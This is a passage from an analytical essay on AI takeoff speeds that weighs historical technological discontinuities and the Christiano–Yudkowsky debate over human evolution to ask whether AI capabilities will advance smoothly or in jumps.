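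The size of a discontinuity also depends on how the record is defined. The Eiffel Tower was a jump equal to about 10,000 years of progress at the previous rate in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years in the height of the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. The all-time record had risen by less than 20% since the Egyptian pyramids, while the record for structures still standing had fallen and then risen again, so its recent trend was faster.

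Well-funded metrics tend to grow quickly, so their leaps rarely look large when measured in years of previous progress. A researcher could check how much this adds to the contrast between optimized and neglected metrics by also comparing the largest single increase on each metric as a multiple of the previous value. If optimized metrics also had smaller multiples, that would be better evidence that effort makes progress smoother.

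### The *Great Eastern*

Of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities, the *Great Eastern* fits the gradualist claim best. The engineers Brunel and John Scott Russell designed it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. AI Impacts calculates that it measured 22,990 tons on the scale then in use, which estimated cargo capacity from length and width. The Royal Navy's largest warship of 1852 had about a sixth of that tonnage. The ship's tonnage gives a discontinuity of 416 years, and its weight gives one of 407 years on an exponential trend.

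New materials explain part of the jump. Wooden hulls were near their limit by the 1850s, and the navy's longest wooden frigates strained so badly that their seams opened. The *Great Eastern* had a double hull of wrought iron. But other builders could use iron too. In 1860 the navy launched HMS *Warrior*, one of its first two iron-hulled armoured ships, which was less than 50% larger by tonnage than the largest wooden warship. The *Great Eastern* was almost four times the size of *Warrior*. The navy wanted large ships and had to justify their cost, so *Warrior* is a fair indication of how large a ship was worth paying for.

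The rest of the jump seems to have come from Brunel's own ambition. Nuño Sempere investigated the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and concluded that one person who disregards economic incentives can cause a sizeable discontinuity. He quotes Brunel telling others, "I cannot act under any supervision". Sempere cautions that he heard of the case because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such discontinuities happen.

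The ship lost money for several reasons. Traffic to the East was never heavy enough to use it there, so its owners ran it across the Atlantic, where it couldn't match the speed and performance of existing ships. A boiler exploded on the first voyage and killed six people. Later a rock tore an 83-foot-long hole in the outer hull, and no dry dock in the United States was big enough for repairs. Its first American venture earned $120,000, but the company had expected $700,000 and owed $5,000 a day in interest. The owners sold it in 1864, and it spent the next ten years laying telegraph cables.

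Nobody launched a longer ship until 1899, or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901. Sempere compared the lengths of passenger ships and put the discontinuity at 41 years, the time other builders took to catch up. AI Impacts' figure is ten times larger because it measures how long warship tonnage would have taken to reach this ship's size at its old growth rate of about 0.4% a year. Both figures are legitimate, but the number of years means little unless the method is given.

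On the gradualist account, iron let builders make bigger ships than anyone found worth making, and Brunel built up to that limit at a loss. This reading relies on the company's accounts, because AI Impacts had no long series for profit per ship or cost per passenger. It also depends on treating passenger ships separately from warships, because navies had been paying for size for two centuries.

The Paris Gun is a similar case. In 1918 the German army used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, while the previous altitude record that AI Impacts found was about one mile. The altitude was a by-product of range, for which the army accepted poor accuracy, a small payload and a barrel that wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time before anyone found a use for it, which in this case was to frighten the people of Paris.

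### Penicillin and the cotton gin

Some famous inventions produced no large jump in the metrics people cared about. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis. The largest drop below the trend equaled five years of progress and came around 1940, before American manufacturers had made enough penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases showed no discontinuity either, though the data begin only three years before mass production.

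Among syphilis patients who completed treatment, penicillin doesn't seem to have cured a higher proportion than the older arsenic and bismuth therapy, which reportedly cured over 90%. But the older therapy took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full course. Penicillin cut treatment to about eight days, so nearly everyone could finish it. That hugely reduced the total burden of treatment, but the previous few decades had also brought impressive progress. As recently as 1910, doctors relied on mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have worked. Gradualists expect this pattern, in which one great advance follows another, where people are trying hard. The steep earlier trend also makes any new advance look smaller on AI Impacts' scale.

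Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a less certain case. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. The researchers say they are most interested in metrics people were trying to improve, such as the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, but that cost was too hard to measure, so they used output per worker. This metric doesn't account for the price of the machine, the skill needed to run it, or damage to the fibre, which was worse with Whitney's design.

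The indirect evidence on cost is mixed. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but some growers kept using the older foot-powered type for at least another sixty. American cotton production was already growing very quickly before 1793 and continued on much the same trend. AI Impacts tentatively doubts there was a large jump in cost per unit of value, but thinks there may have been a moderate one.

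The two earlier gins that the researchers distrusted also show how the size of a discontinuity depends on the growth rate before it. Doubling a worker's output equals almost 1,400 years of progress at a growth rate of 0.05% a year, but about 18 years at the later rate of 4%. The obscure foot gin of 1747 could therefore count as a thousand-year discontinuity without being a greater invention than Whitney's gin.

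### Samples that nobody picked for their jumps

Sempere later tried to estimate how common discontinuities are in a less biased sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the sample) and guessed that about a third of those (8% of the sample) would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust.

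The list's editors had not been looking for jumps, which is an advantage over AI Impacts' set, but Sempere relied on quick judgments instead of measurements. AI Impacts had measured trends for eight of the same technologies, and it found large robust discontinuities in three of the seven that he had rated as plausibly big. If that proportion held for all 12 technologies he rated that way, about five of the 50 on the list, or 10%, would have one. AI Impacts found such discontinuities in 32% of its trends. That is higher, as one would expect if its selection of trends inflated the figure. The comparison is rough, because one technology can affect many metrics.

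Sempere also divided his technologies into broad ones, with several major subfields, and narrower ones. In each group, 24% of the technologies had big discontinuities. This is weak evidence against the idea that breadth alone makes progress smooth, although a broad technology is not the same as a broad metric. He did not sort the technologies by how much people had been spending on them, so his survey gives a general rate of discontinuities but doesn't show how effort affects it.

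Unit cost is closer to the kind of metric the gradualist claim is about, because manufacturers have an obvious reason to reduce it. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and tested six formulas by fitting each to the earlier part of a series and predicting the rest. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total past production doubles. A generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well. Both formulas would have been much less accurate if costs had often broken sharply from their trends.

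Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, modelled costs as a random walk with drift. In the simplest version, each year's change in the logarithm of cost is a steady decline plus a random shock. They tested the model on 53 technologies and found that it described the size of past forecasting errors well.

In a model like this, the size of a discontinuity is the favourable shock divided by μ. If the typical shock is as large as the yearly decline, a ten-year discontinuity in a single year requires a shock ten times the typical size. This would practically never happen if the shocks follow a normal distribution. For example, a product whose cost had been falling by 10% a year would have to become 69% cheaper within one year.

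This is the strongest evidence that at least one heavily optimized kind of metric usually moves smoothly. It does not show that effort is the reason, because neither study had a matching group of neglected metrics. The way discontinuities are measured also makes a jump less likely to count as one when costs are already falling quickly, as with any fast-moving metric.

A cost series for one product starts when that product goes on sale and follows only that product, so it can also miss the moment when a different product takes over. The cost of a task could drop suddenly when buyers switch to a new method, even if the old and new methods had each been getting cheaper at a steady rate. Grace noticed the same pattern in altitude records, where rockets could improve steadily for years below the overall record and then make it climb sharply once they passed everything else.

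## How jumps reach metrics people were trying to improve

Shipping lines competed for 80 years to cross the Atlantic faster, and armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries. Crossing speed and explosive power both jumped anyway, by hundreds or thousands of years of progress at the old rates. Jumps like these can reach a metric that people are already trying to improve by four routes:

- A technology that has been improving elsewhere passes a threshold that had kept it out of the contest.
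- Scientists discover a new physical effect.
- A different technology replaces the old one.
- Somebody suddenly spends far more than anyone had before.

Several of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust discontinuities combine two of these.

### Planes and the width of the Atlantic

Steamships got faster gradually. According to Transport Geography's *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, a crossing took more than ten days in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of at least ten years among the liners' speed records, a ten-year jump by the *Oregon* in 1884. In June 1919, two British aviators, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was about four times the liners' record, a discontinuity of 351 years.

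The earliest planes flew only hundreds of feet, as Grace points out, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Until a plane could fly that far, its speed could not count toward the crossing record. Planes had not suddenly become faster. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of ten years or more in the general airspeed record between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year one in 1956.

The jump grew because planes kept getting faster before they had enough range to compete with liners. Grace puts the Wright brothers' 1903 plane at about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, roughly the record average speed of a liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners' trend, which is too little to report. Between 1903 and 1919, planes gained about 5 knots a year by this reckoning, while the liners' record had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year. Each year without the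 necessary range therefore added about 22 years to the eventual discontinuity, and 16 such years account for nearly all of it. The calculation slightly favors the 1903 plane because it compares a plane's top speed with a liner's average.

Extrapolating the crossing record alone would have given about 28 knots for 1919. But planes were already much faster than ships and their range was growing, so someone who also followed planes could have estimated the size of the jump years ahead, though not its exact date. Some people did expect planes to cross, since the *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for it before the First World War.

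Crossing speed was heavily optimized before 1919 if we count all efforts to improve it, whatever the method. A gradualist can reply that nobody was building planes to break the liners' record. The prize allowed 72 hours to cross 1,600 miles, an average of about 22 miles an hour, which was slower than the best liners. The flight also didn't give ordinary travellers a service they could buy, and shipping companies only started to abandon their liner services in the 1950s. The speed of regular passenger services, for which the Blue Riband was awarded, did not jump in 1919.

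AI Impacts finds some support for the gradualist claim in the same records. Progress was steady while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband. After planes took over the record, people seem to have cared less about it, and four more discontinuities of 19 to 25 years followed. For example, an airliner set a subsonic record in 1979, apparently without much planning. The aircraft dated from 1965 and could probably have set the record earlier. AI Impacts calls this weak support, and there are two more reasons for caution. The largest jump came at the end of the period when the record got the most attention. The data on planes are also much sparser than the data on liners, with a fifteen-year gap before Concorde's record in 1973, and sparse data make jumps look bigger.

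### Missiles that had to be fast

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at about 10,000 knots. The previous record for anything that could carry a weapon across the Atlantic was 288 knots, which a Lockheed Constellation airliner set in 1945, so the R-7 was a discontinuity of about 500 years.

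A slow plane can cross an ocean if it carries enough fuel, but a slow ballistic missile can't, because its engines burn only at the start and it coasts the rest of the way. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels this far:

range = 2 × (horizontal speed)² ÷ g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots, which agrees with Grace's estimate. AI Impacts calculates that the R-7 would have been a hundred-year discontinuity at any speed of 2,314 knots or more. A missile flying at 2,314 knots would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres. The researchers are unsure how fast the R-7 flew, but any missile that could make the crossing would have been fast enough to break the trend.

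Grace adds that the jump was not inevitable. If rockets had improved no faster than planes, planes might have been nearly as fast as rockets by the time a rocket could cross the ocean. But rockets were improving faster, and anyone who compared the two trends could have predicted that delivery speed would jump once a missile had the range. People had even better warning than with planes, because the formula gives the minimum speed of a successful missile before anyone has built one.

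Governments were spending heavily on ways to deliver weapons, so neglect is an unlikely explanation for this jump. Grace estimates that the missile cut the shortest flight time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The jump may have been smaller in total response time, from the order to the explosion. According to New Space Economy, the R-7 took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, so it could have taken longer than a bomber that was already loaded and fuelled. Response time improved with later missiles.

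In both cases, the record for crossing the Atlantic was a narrow metric that counted only complete crossings, so it excluded anything that could go only three-quarters of the way. Progress in planes and rockets was visible elsewhere, and the jump came from this rule. A forecaster can look for such rules in advance, but would also have to predict which of the technologies that fall short will eventually qualify.

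### Nuclear weapons on two metrics

Explosives makers compare the energy their products release with that of the same weight of TNT. By this measure, gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, releases about half as much energy as TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 released about twice as much. More than 1,100 years of work had therefore improved the figure about fourfold, or by roughly 0.1% a year. In 1945 Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, released about 4,500 times as much energy as its weight in TNT.

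AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates a jump of about 7,000 years. The size of the jump depends on how one draws the trend, but it is still more than 3,000 years if the trend is linear or leaves out gunpowder. The estimate is slightly low because the bomb's weight includes its casing and machinery, while the weights for earlier explosives don't.

AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump mainly because atomic nuclei hold vastly more energy than chemical bonds, though people often attribute the suddenness to the minimum amount of material a chain reaction needs to sustain itself. A bomb a hundred times weaker than Fat Man for its weight would still have been more than 2,500 years ahead of the trend. Planes, by contrast, were no better than ships when they first flew.

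By contrast, AI Impacts concludes that it is unclear whether the first nuclear weapons improved energy per dollar at all. In 2014 dollars, the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 when bought as TNT and about $5,600 when bought as ammonium nitrate. From an early nuclear bomb, the same energy cost about $16,800 if one counts only the expense of making one more bomb, or about $111,000 if one spreads the cost of the whole project over the first nine bombs.

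These figures are very rough. The cost of a single bomb, $25 million at the time, comes from an anecdote about an admiral's remark to the pilot before take-off. The prices of the older explosives leave out casings and fuses, so complete conventional bombs would have cost more. There is also no long series of prices, so AI Impacts couldn't have measured a discontinuity on this metric even if there had been one. The data rule out a huge and immediate fall in cost, but not a moderate one.

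Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, saw some support for the gradualist view in this contrast, arguing that people care more about the cost of an explosion than about the weight of the explosive. But she acknowledged that people also care "quite a bit" about power per weight. Armies especially do, because planes and guns can carry only a limited load.

Grace also raised an objection to her own conclusion. One plane can deliver a nuclear weapon, but delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs takes many planes, and planes and crews seem to cost much more than bombs. The cost of delivering destruction may therefore have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

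A rough calculation suggests that either nuclear bombs or TNT could be the cheaper way to destroy a given area once one includes the cost of the planes. If a plane carries the same weight either way, matching the energy of one Fat Man takes about 4,500 planeloads of TNT. But the radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so 4,500 times the energy destroys only about 270 times the area. Destroying the same area therefore takes one nuclear bomb, at about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or 270 planeloads of TNT, at about $13 million plus the cost of the flights. The nuclear raid is cheaper only if each flight costs more than about $1.2 million. This calculation leaves out fire, radiation and the value of surprise.

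Other metrics would be even closer to what governments wanted, such as the effect on a country's chance of winning the war, which Grace mentions but nobody has tried to measure. In wartime, planes and crews may be scarcer than money, so energy per weight could matter more than energy per dollar. A gradualist who calls cost the real metric may be right about peacetime buyers, but needs a reason for choosing cost other than that it didn't clearly jump.

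Later costs also fit a gradual decline better than a sudden drop. A plan from around 2013 to build 3,000 weapons implies a cost of about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, roughly a fortieth of the cost for the early bombs. AI Impacts warns that this estimate is very approximate, partly because some of the weapons may be refurbished old ones. If it is roughly right, the cost fell by an average of 5% or 6% a year.

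### The transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took about nine days. That August, a telegraph cable began carrying messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures this as a discontinuity of 2,085 years. The cable failed within weeks. A working replacement in 1866 produced a second discontinuity, of 1,335 years.

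The size of the jump depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts chose 140 characters, a length it calls somewhat arbitrary. A ship took nine days to carry either a note or a book, but each word added to the time by cable. Queen Victoria's opening message of 98 words took 16 hours. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, assuming the sender had already written it down.

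That threshold is approximate because the cable's speed varied. Operators often had to confirm and repeat weak signals. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), President Buchanan's 149-word reply took only ten hours. At that speed, the cable would have beaten a nine-day ship for messages of up to about 3,200 words. An engineer tried to strengthen the signals by raising the voltage, which destroyed the insulation after only 400 messages.

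The first cable was thus a huge advance for short messages but no advance for long reports. Short messages mattered most to people who wanted to know a price or the outcome of a battle. People were also clearly trying to speed up communication. The American and British governments backed the first cable, according to The Durango Herald, and the 1866 cable, laid by the *Great Eastern*, was profitable right away.

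The second cable was much faster than the first, but it was a smaller discontinuity, measured in years of progress at the previous rate, because the first cable had already made the trend steeper.

Companies already used the telegraph on land before 1858. As with planes, a threshold kept it out of the Atlantic record, since a cable that stops partway across the ocean delivers no messages. AI Impacts expected transatlantic message speed to be jumpier than message speed in general for this reason. The telegraph still differed from planes in how it gained its speed. A plane carries a person faster than a ship does, but a telegraph sends only a signal, so its speed had never been limited in the way a ship's was, and better steam engines could not have closed the gap.

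A broader measure of the same technology looks smooth. Engineers multiply the amount of information a link can carry each second by the distance it covers. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports no discontinuity of ten years or more in this product between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts warns that the page has uncorrected errors but thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion. However, the gradualist claim is about metrics that people care about. Merchants in London cared how quickly news arrived from New York, and that metric jumped when the telegraph brought the news nine days sooner.

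It was not a surprise, however. Engineers tried to lay a cable five times, in 1857, twice in 1858, in 1865 and in 1866, and after each failure the public knew roughly what a success would bring, but not when it would come. Grace suggests that the persistence of Cyrus Field, an American businessman, may have brought fast communication forward by years. He led all five attempts, put in his own money and kept founding companies after other investors lost interest. She doubts that he made much difference to the size of either jump, because a later cable would have beaten ships by a similar margin.

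### The Manhattan Project and sudden spending

The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. Grace presumes that this was a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. The project looks like a clear example of uneven effort causing a jump in a metric people were trying to improve.

A sudden increase in spending can produce a jump that the same money would not have produced if it had arrived slowly. A shipbuilder who spread the extra spending over several decades would build a series of gradually larger ships, and no single one would break the trend by much. Brunel's decision to build the *Great Eastern* at once, instead of working up to its size gradually, therefore explains much of its lead. Christiano similarly explains AlphaGo as the result of a rise in spending.

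Sudden spending made the atomic bomb arrive early, but physics determined how far above the trend it would be. About 90% of the project's money went on building factories and producing material that could sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb with less than the minimum amount of that material would not work. If the United States had spread the spending over 30 years, the first successful weapon would still have released thousands of times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The jump was equivalent to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, and slower spending would have reduced it by 30 years at most.

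The spending was also a response to the discovery. Nuclear weapons were both abruptly better and extremely expensive, but Grace concluded that people had not been waiting for them to become worth the cost. A few years before 1945, even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible.

AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* reaches a similar conclusion. The United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as its government realized that it was feasible, so the bomb seems to have been worth paying for before scientists discovered that it was possible. This jump had a different cause from jumps on neglected metrics, where unused improvements build up. People were looking for more powerful explosives but did not know where to look, and spending more on chemical explosives would not have led them to nuclear weapons.

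A new physical effect also gives less warning than the other routes. Planes flew for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop, and telegraph companies had working lines on land before anyone connected the continents. Only a few years passed between general disbelief in the atomic bomb and a working weapon, and the work was secret for much of that time.

### Sorting the ten events

The table sorts the ten large robust events by how hard people were trying to raise each metric beforehand. "Strong" means organizations were spending substantial sums to raise the metric itself. "Some" means people valued it mainly as a means to something else, or worked on it with modest resources. "Little" means it moved as a by-product or there is no sign of sustained effort. Neither AI Impacts nor Grace assigned these labels in their published accounts, and several are debatable.

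| Event | Metric | Jump in years | Effort beforehand | Main route | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Little: the record had risen from 5 to 13 metres in 7,000 years | Rise in spending | Probably |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Some: owners and navies wanted size for other ends | Rise in spending, helped by iron | Probably |
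| First working telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Strong: two governments backed it | Replacement | No |
| Second working telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Strong: investors paid for repeated attempts | Replacement | No |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Little: altitude was a by-product of range | Rise in spending for an unusual purpose | Yes |
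| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Strong: liners competed for the record | Threshold | No |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | Some: engineers wanted long spans where traffic justified them | Rise in spending, helped by a new design theory | Unclear |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 | Strong: armies had long wanted it | New physical effect | No |
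| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Payload speed | About 500 | Strong: governments were paying for faster delivery | Threshold | No |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Some: physicists had been raising it since 1911 | New physical effect | Unclear |

Under this coding, three of the ten events fit the claim, five do not, and two are unclear. Jumps therefore do not occur only on neglected metrics. The count also does not support the weaker claim that they occur mainly on neglected metrics, although ten events are too few to refute it.

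The bridge shows why some cases are hard to classify. Engineers had always cared about long spans, but only where there was something worth crossing, and this bridge joined New York to New Jersey and became the busiest road bridge in the world. Its designer also relied on a theory, still unconfirmed at the time, that long decks could be much less stiff. When the upper deck opened, its length was about 350 times its thickness, compared with about 60 times for a typical long suspension span. Money, demand and a new idea all contributed, but the record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

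Someone determined to defend the claim could reclassify most of the cases by arguing that people really cared about broader metrics. The 1919 flight offered no regular service, the R-7 took most of a day to prepare, the 1858 cable soon failed, and the first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than TNT. On that view, four of the five cases that don't fit the claim would fit it. If the two unclear cases also counted as neglected, only the 1866 cable would still contradict the claim, because it worked permanently and made money at once.

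A critic could argue instead that nine of the ten jumps, all but the pyramid, came on metrics that somebody was trying to raise. Navies had paid for larger warships for two centuries. The German army wanted range from the Paris Gun, and range largely determines how high a shell goes. Bridge engineers and physicists were trying to beat their records. The number of jumps counted as being on metrics nobody was optimizing can therefore be anything from one to nine, depending on choices that people make when they already know which metrics jumped.

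Hindsight can also make a metric look more heavily optimized than it was, because historians pay more attention to people who tried to achieve something that then happened. Field received a gold medal from the US Congress, and historians wrote about him, because his cable worked. Many people may have tried just as hard to improve metrics that never jumped, and their efforts would support the gradualists if anyone had recorded them.

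The five cases that count against the claim are also less independent than they look. Four are Atlantic crossings, and the fifth is a bomb. In those four, a ship, plane, missile or cable counts only if it gets all the way across. AI Impacts would have found much smoother progress in its own data if it had studied flying speed or telegraph performance alone.

Even classifying all ten events correctly would not show whether effort makes jumps rarer, because the ten events leave out the metrics that stayed smooth. If the survey had included three times as many optimized metrics as neglected ones, and the jumps were split evenly between the two groups, each optimized metric would have been only a third as likely to have a jump.

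## Human evolution as a disputed test case

The most disputed example in the takeoff debate is human evolution, not a technology. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived a few million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. Humans have since spread over the planet and built nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees still live in African forests and make simple tools. According to *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on the lessons of natural selection for advanced AI, humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals.

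Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, and advocates of fast takeoff infer that a modest improvement in a mind, including an AI, can greatly increase its effects. Yudkowsky told Christiano that chimps have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

Those percentages are rhetorical, since nobody knows how to count brain technology. Counting neurons gives a wider gap, with about 28 billion in a chimpanzee and 86 billion in a human. But an African elephant has around 250 billion, so neuron count can't be the whole explanation.

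### What natural selection rewarded

The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argued that natural selection was not rewarding the abilities that make humans powerful. A chimp's reproductive success depends only slightly on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. He thinks humans evolved only because of this slight dependence. But it was weak enough that simple changes could have made chimps much better at these things without selection favouring those changes.

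On this account, chimps are nearly useless because evolution did not select them for usefulness. The jump in usefulness from chimps to humans therefore came on a metric that evolution was not optimizing, so it is a poor guide to what happens when engineers aim at usefulness from the start.

Intelligence turned out to be very useful for reproduction, but Christiano gives two reasons to doubt that selection for fitness was therefore selection for intelligence all along. Selection has no foresight, so it can't favour a skill for its benefits to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, while much of the benefit of intelligence goes to groups. If a gene gives its carriers 1% more surviving children than their neighbours, it spreads. If somebody invents a better way to store food and everyone in the group copies it, they might all have 10% more surviving children. That gain is larger,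 but it doesn't favour any gene within the group over another.

Christiano added that evolutionary pressures change too, since a skill that had been worth little can quickly become valuable when a creature or its surroundings change. This resembles engineers ignoring a metric for 40 years and then starting to optimize it. He said something similar often happens while a single AI system is training, but he did not expect it to happen to the field as a whole.

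AI Impacts takes much the same view. It describes evolution's target as the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially, and finds it unclear whether humans were unusually far ahead of earlier hominids (humans' close relatives, living and extinct) by that standard. If humans were not, a designer aiming for human-like success could probably have made a creature with a chimp-sized brain and somewhat worse versions of human abilities.

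But nobody has measured how far ahead humans were. The gradualist claim implies that hominids' reproductive success rose smoothly while their effect on the world jumped, but there is good evidence only for the jump. The example is compatible with the claim about optimized metrics but can't confirm it.

### How far the example can move a forecast

Christiano also argued that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much the chimp comparison can change a reasonable person's view of the nature of intelligence. This limit follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

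Compare two hypotheses. On the lumpy hypothesis, intelligence tends to arrive in jumps even when designers aim at it, and on the smooth hypothesis it does not. Let p be the probability, if the smooth hypothesis is true, that natural selection would neglect useful intelligence for a long time and then produce it in a rush. The jump that occurred then has a probability of at least p on the smooth hypothesis and at most 1 on the lumpy one. Therefore:

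factor by which the odds of the lumpy hypothesis rise ≤ 1 ÷ p

Someone who initially gives the lumpy hypothesis a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. If p is 50%, the jump can at most double those odds, raising the probability to 33%. If p is 10%, the jump can at most multiply them by ten, raising the probability to 71%.

The bound is useful only if Christiano's explanation was fairly likely before anyone looked at the outcome. Yudkowsky doubted that it was, replying that theories that are used to explain away a few awkward data points often have low prior probabilities. Neither gave a figure for p, which is hard to estimate fairly because everyone already knows how human evolution turned out.

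### Small changes with wide effects

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that selection had not optimized humans or chimps for general usefulness, and that the curve should look at least somewhat different when engineers do optimize for it. But he explained the chimps' limits differently. Building a nuclear plant, he argued, requires chemistry, metallurgy and many other subjects that no animal's ancestors ever faced, so selection could not have trained a species on each one separately. Humans can build one because brains that evolved for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans happened to be general enough to learn those subjects too.

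Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. Yudkowsky argued that if humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small addition to a chimp-like brain must provide them, and engineers could find something similar. This inference doesn't depend on what selection was rewarding, because the abilities would still show that such an addition exists even if they were a side effect of selection for something else.

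He also complained that Christiano's answer supplies no curve for AI. The difference between evolution and engineering is a reason to distrust the curve from chimps to humans, but it doesn't show which curve to use instead. Gradualists have to get that from elsewhere, such as the backlog and averaging arguments or the historical record. The complaint is right, but it applies to Yudkowsky as well. The existence of a small change with wide effects doesn't show how soon engineers will find it or how capable their systems will be by then.

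*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* reaches a similar conclusion from the size of evolution's steps. Each generation differs only slightly from the one before, so if ability still rose quickly, some small changes to a mind must greatly increase its ability. The essay treats this as weak evidence for jumps in AI. A commenter added that if evolution found intelligence by accident while optimizing for something else, people can too, especially if they are looking for it. Another replied that selection may have begun to favour general intelligence only very late. Progress after that could have been continuous, and fast only by evolutionary standards, which would make it poor evidence either way about AI.

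Yudkowsky claimed that the path to humans did not lead through creatures that were 95% as general as humans and had 10% of the impact. This is hard to check because the intermediate species are extinct, including *Homo erectus*, which he called "a slightly worse human". Comparing humans with living chimps leaves out these species, and missing data points make a jump look sharper, as they do in old records of ships and cotton.

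He allowed that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, might progress more gradually. In 2021 he described the language model GPT-3 as less deeply general than a chimp but better than one at a wide variety of text problems. He thought such systems could gain some abilities in a different way, but that a project could still come across the deeper kind of generality before the shallower kind had transformed the economy.

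### Brains, culture and the timing of the jump

Fossil skulls suggest that hominid brains grew from roughly 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today, with many intermediate sizes. That is an average doubling time of about 1.9 million years. Farming, cities and science appeared within about the last 12,000 years, long after human brains had reached their modern size.

Genes change too slowly to explain much of that. In the simplest model, a gene that gives its carriers 1% more surviving children takes about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to spread from 1% of a population to 99%. Yudkowsky agreed that the later gains came from ways of thinking that needed no new brain hardware, which is why they could come so fast.

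Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) centres on this difference in timing. A "sharp left turn" means a sudden leap in AI capabilities. People who expect one often argue that evolution built human minds that then improved far faster than evolution itself, and that AI training will produce something similar. In the section *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope replies that the abilities of individual ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains grew or became more efficient. People could already learn within a lifetime far faster than genes could change, but that learning did not accumulate across generations until culture allowed it to. It then vastly outpaced genetic evolution.

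Planes took the transatlantic speed record in much the same way, once they had enough range to use their existing speed on the crossing. Pope estimates the hidden capacity that culture released at a factor of about a billion. He finds it implausible that AI research has a similar reserve to release over a short period.

He also said that for AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, developers would have to deliberately build one learning system inside another, give the inner one billions of times more optimization power than the outer one, and let it run without supervision. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that sceptics don't normally require an identical mechanism before they count a past event as evidence. That is fair, since planes and telegraph cables jumped by different mechanisms, yet both are evidence that crossing records can jump. But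 the human case would be much stronger evidence if the mechanism matched.

Christiano used culture as an example of a gradual handover. He said we should expect cultural evolution to overtake genetic evolution when the two are about equally fast, and AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history intelligence had ever been exactly as fast as evolution. Stone handaxes suggest that culture once changed about as slowly as genes, since their makers barely altered the basic design in more than a million years. The handover could still have been brief by evolutionary standards.

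It is also hard to tell what set off the change. Humans kept evolving for thousands of generations in societies that already had culture, so a trait that distinguishes them from chimps today may be a result of the change rather than its cause. AI Impacts says its view would depend partly on whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular mental measures, and on how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than from sharing innovations.

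### Would a designer have found culture earlier?

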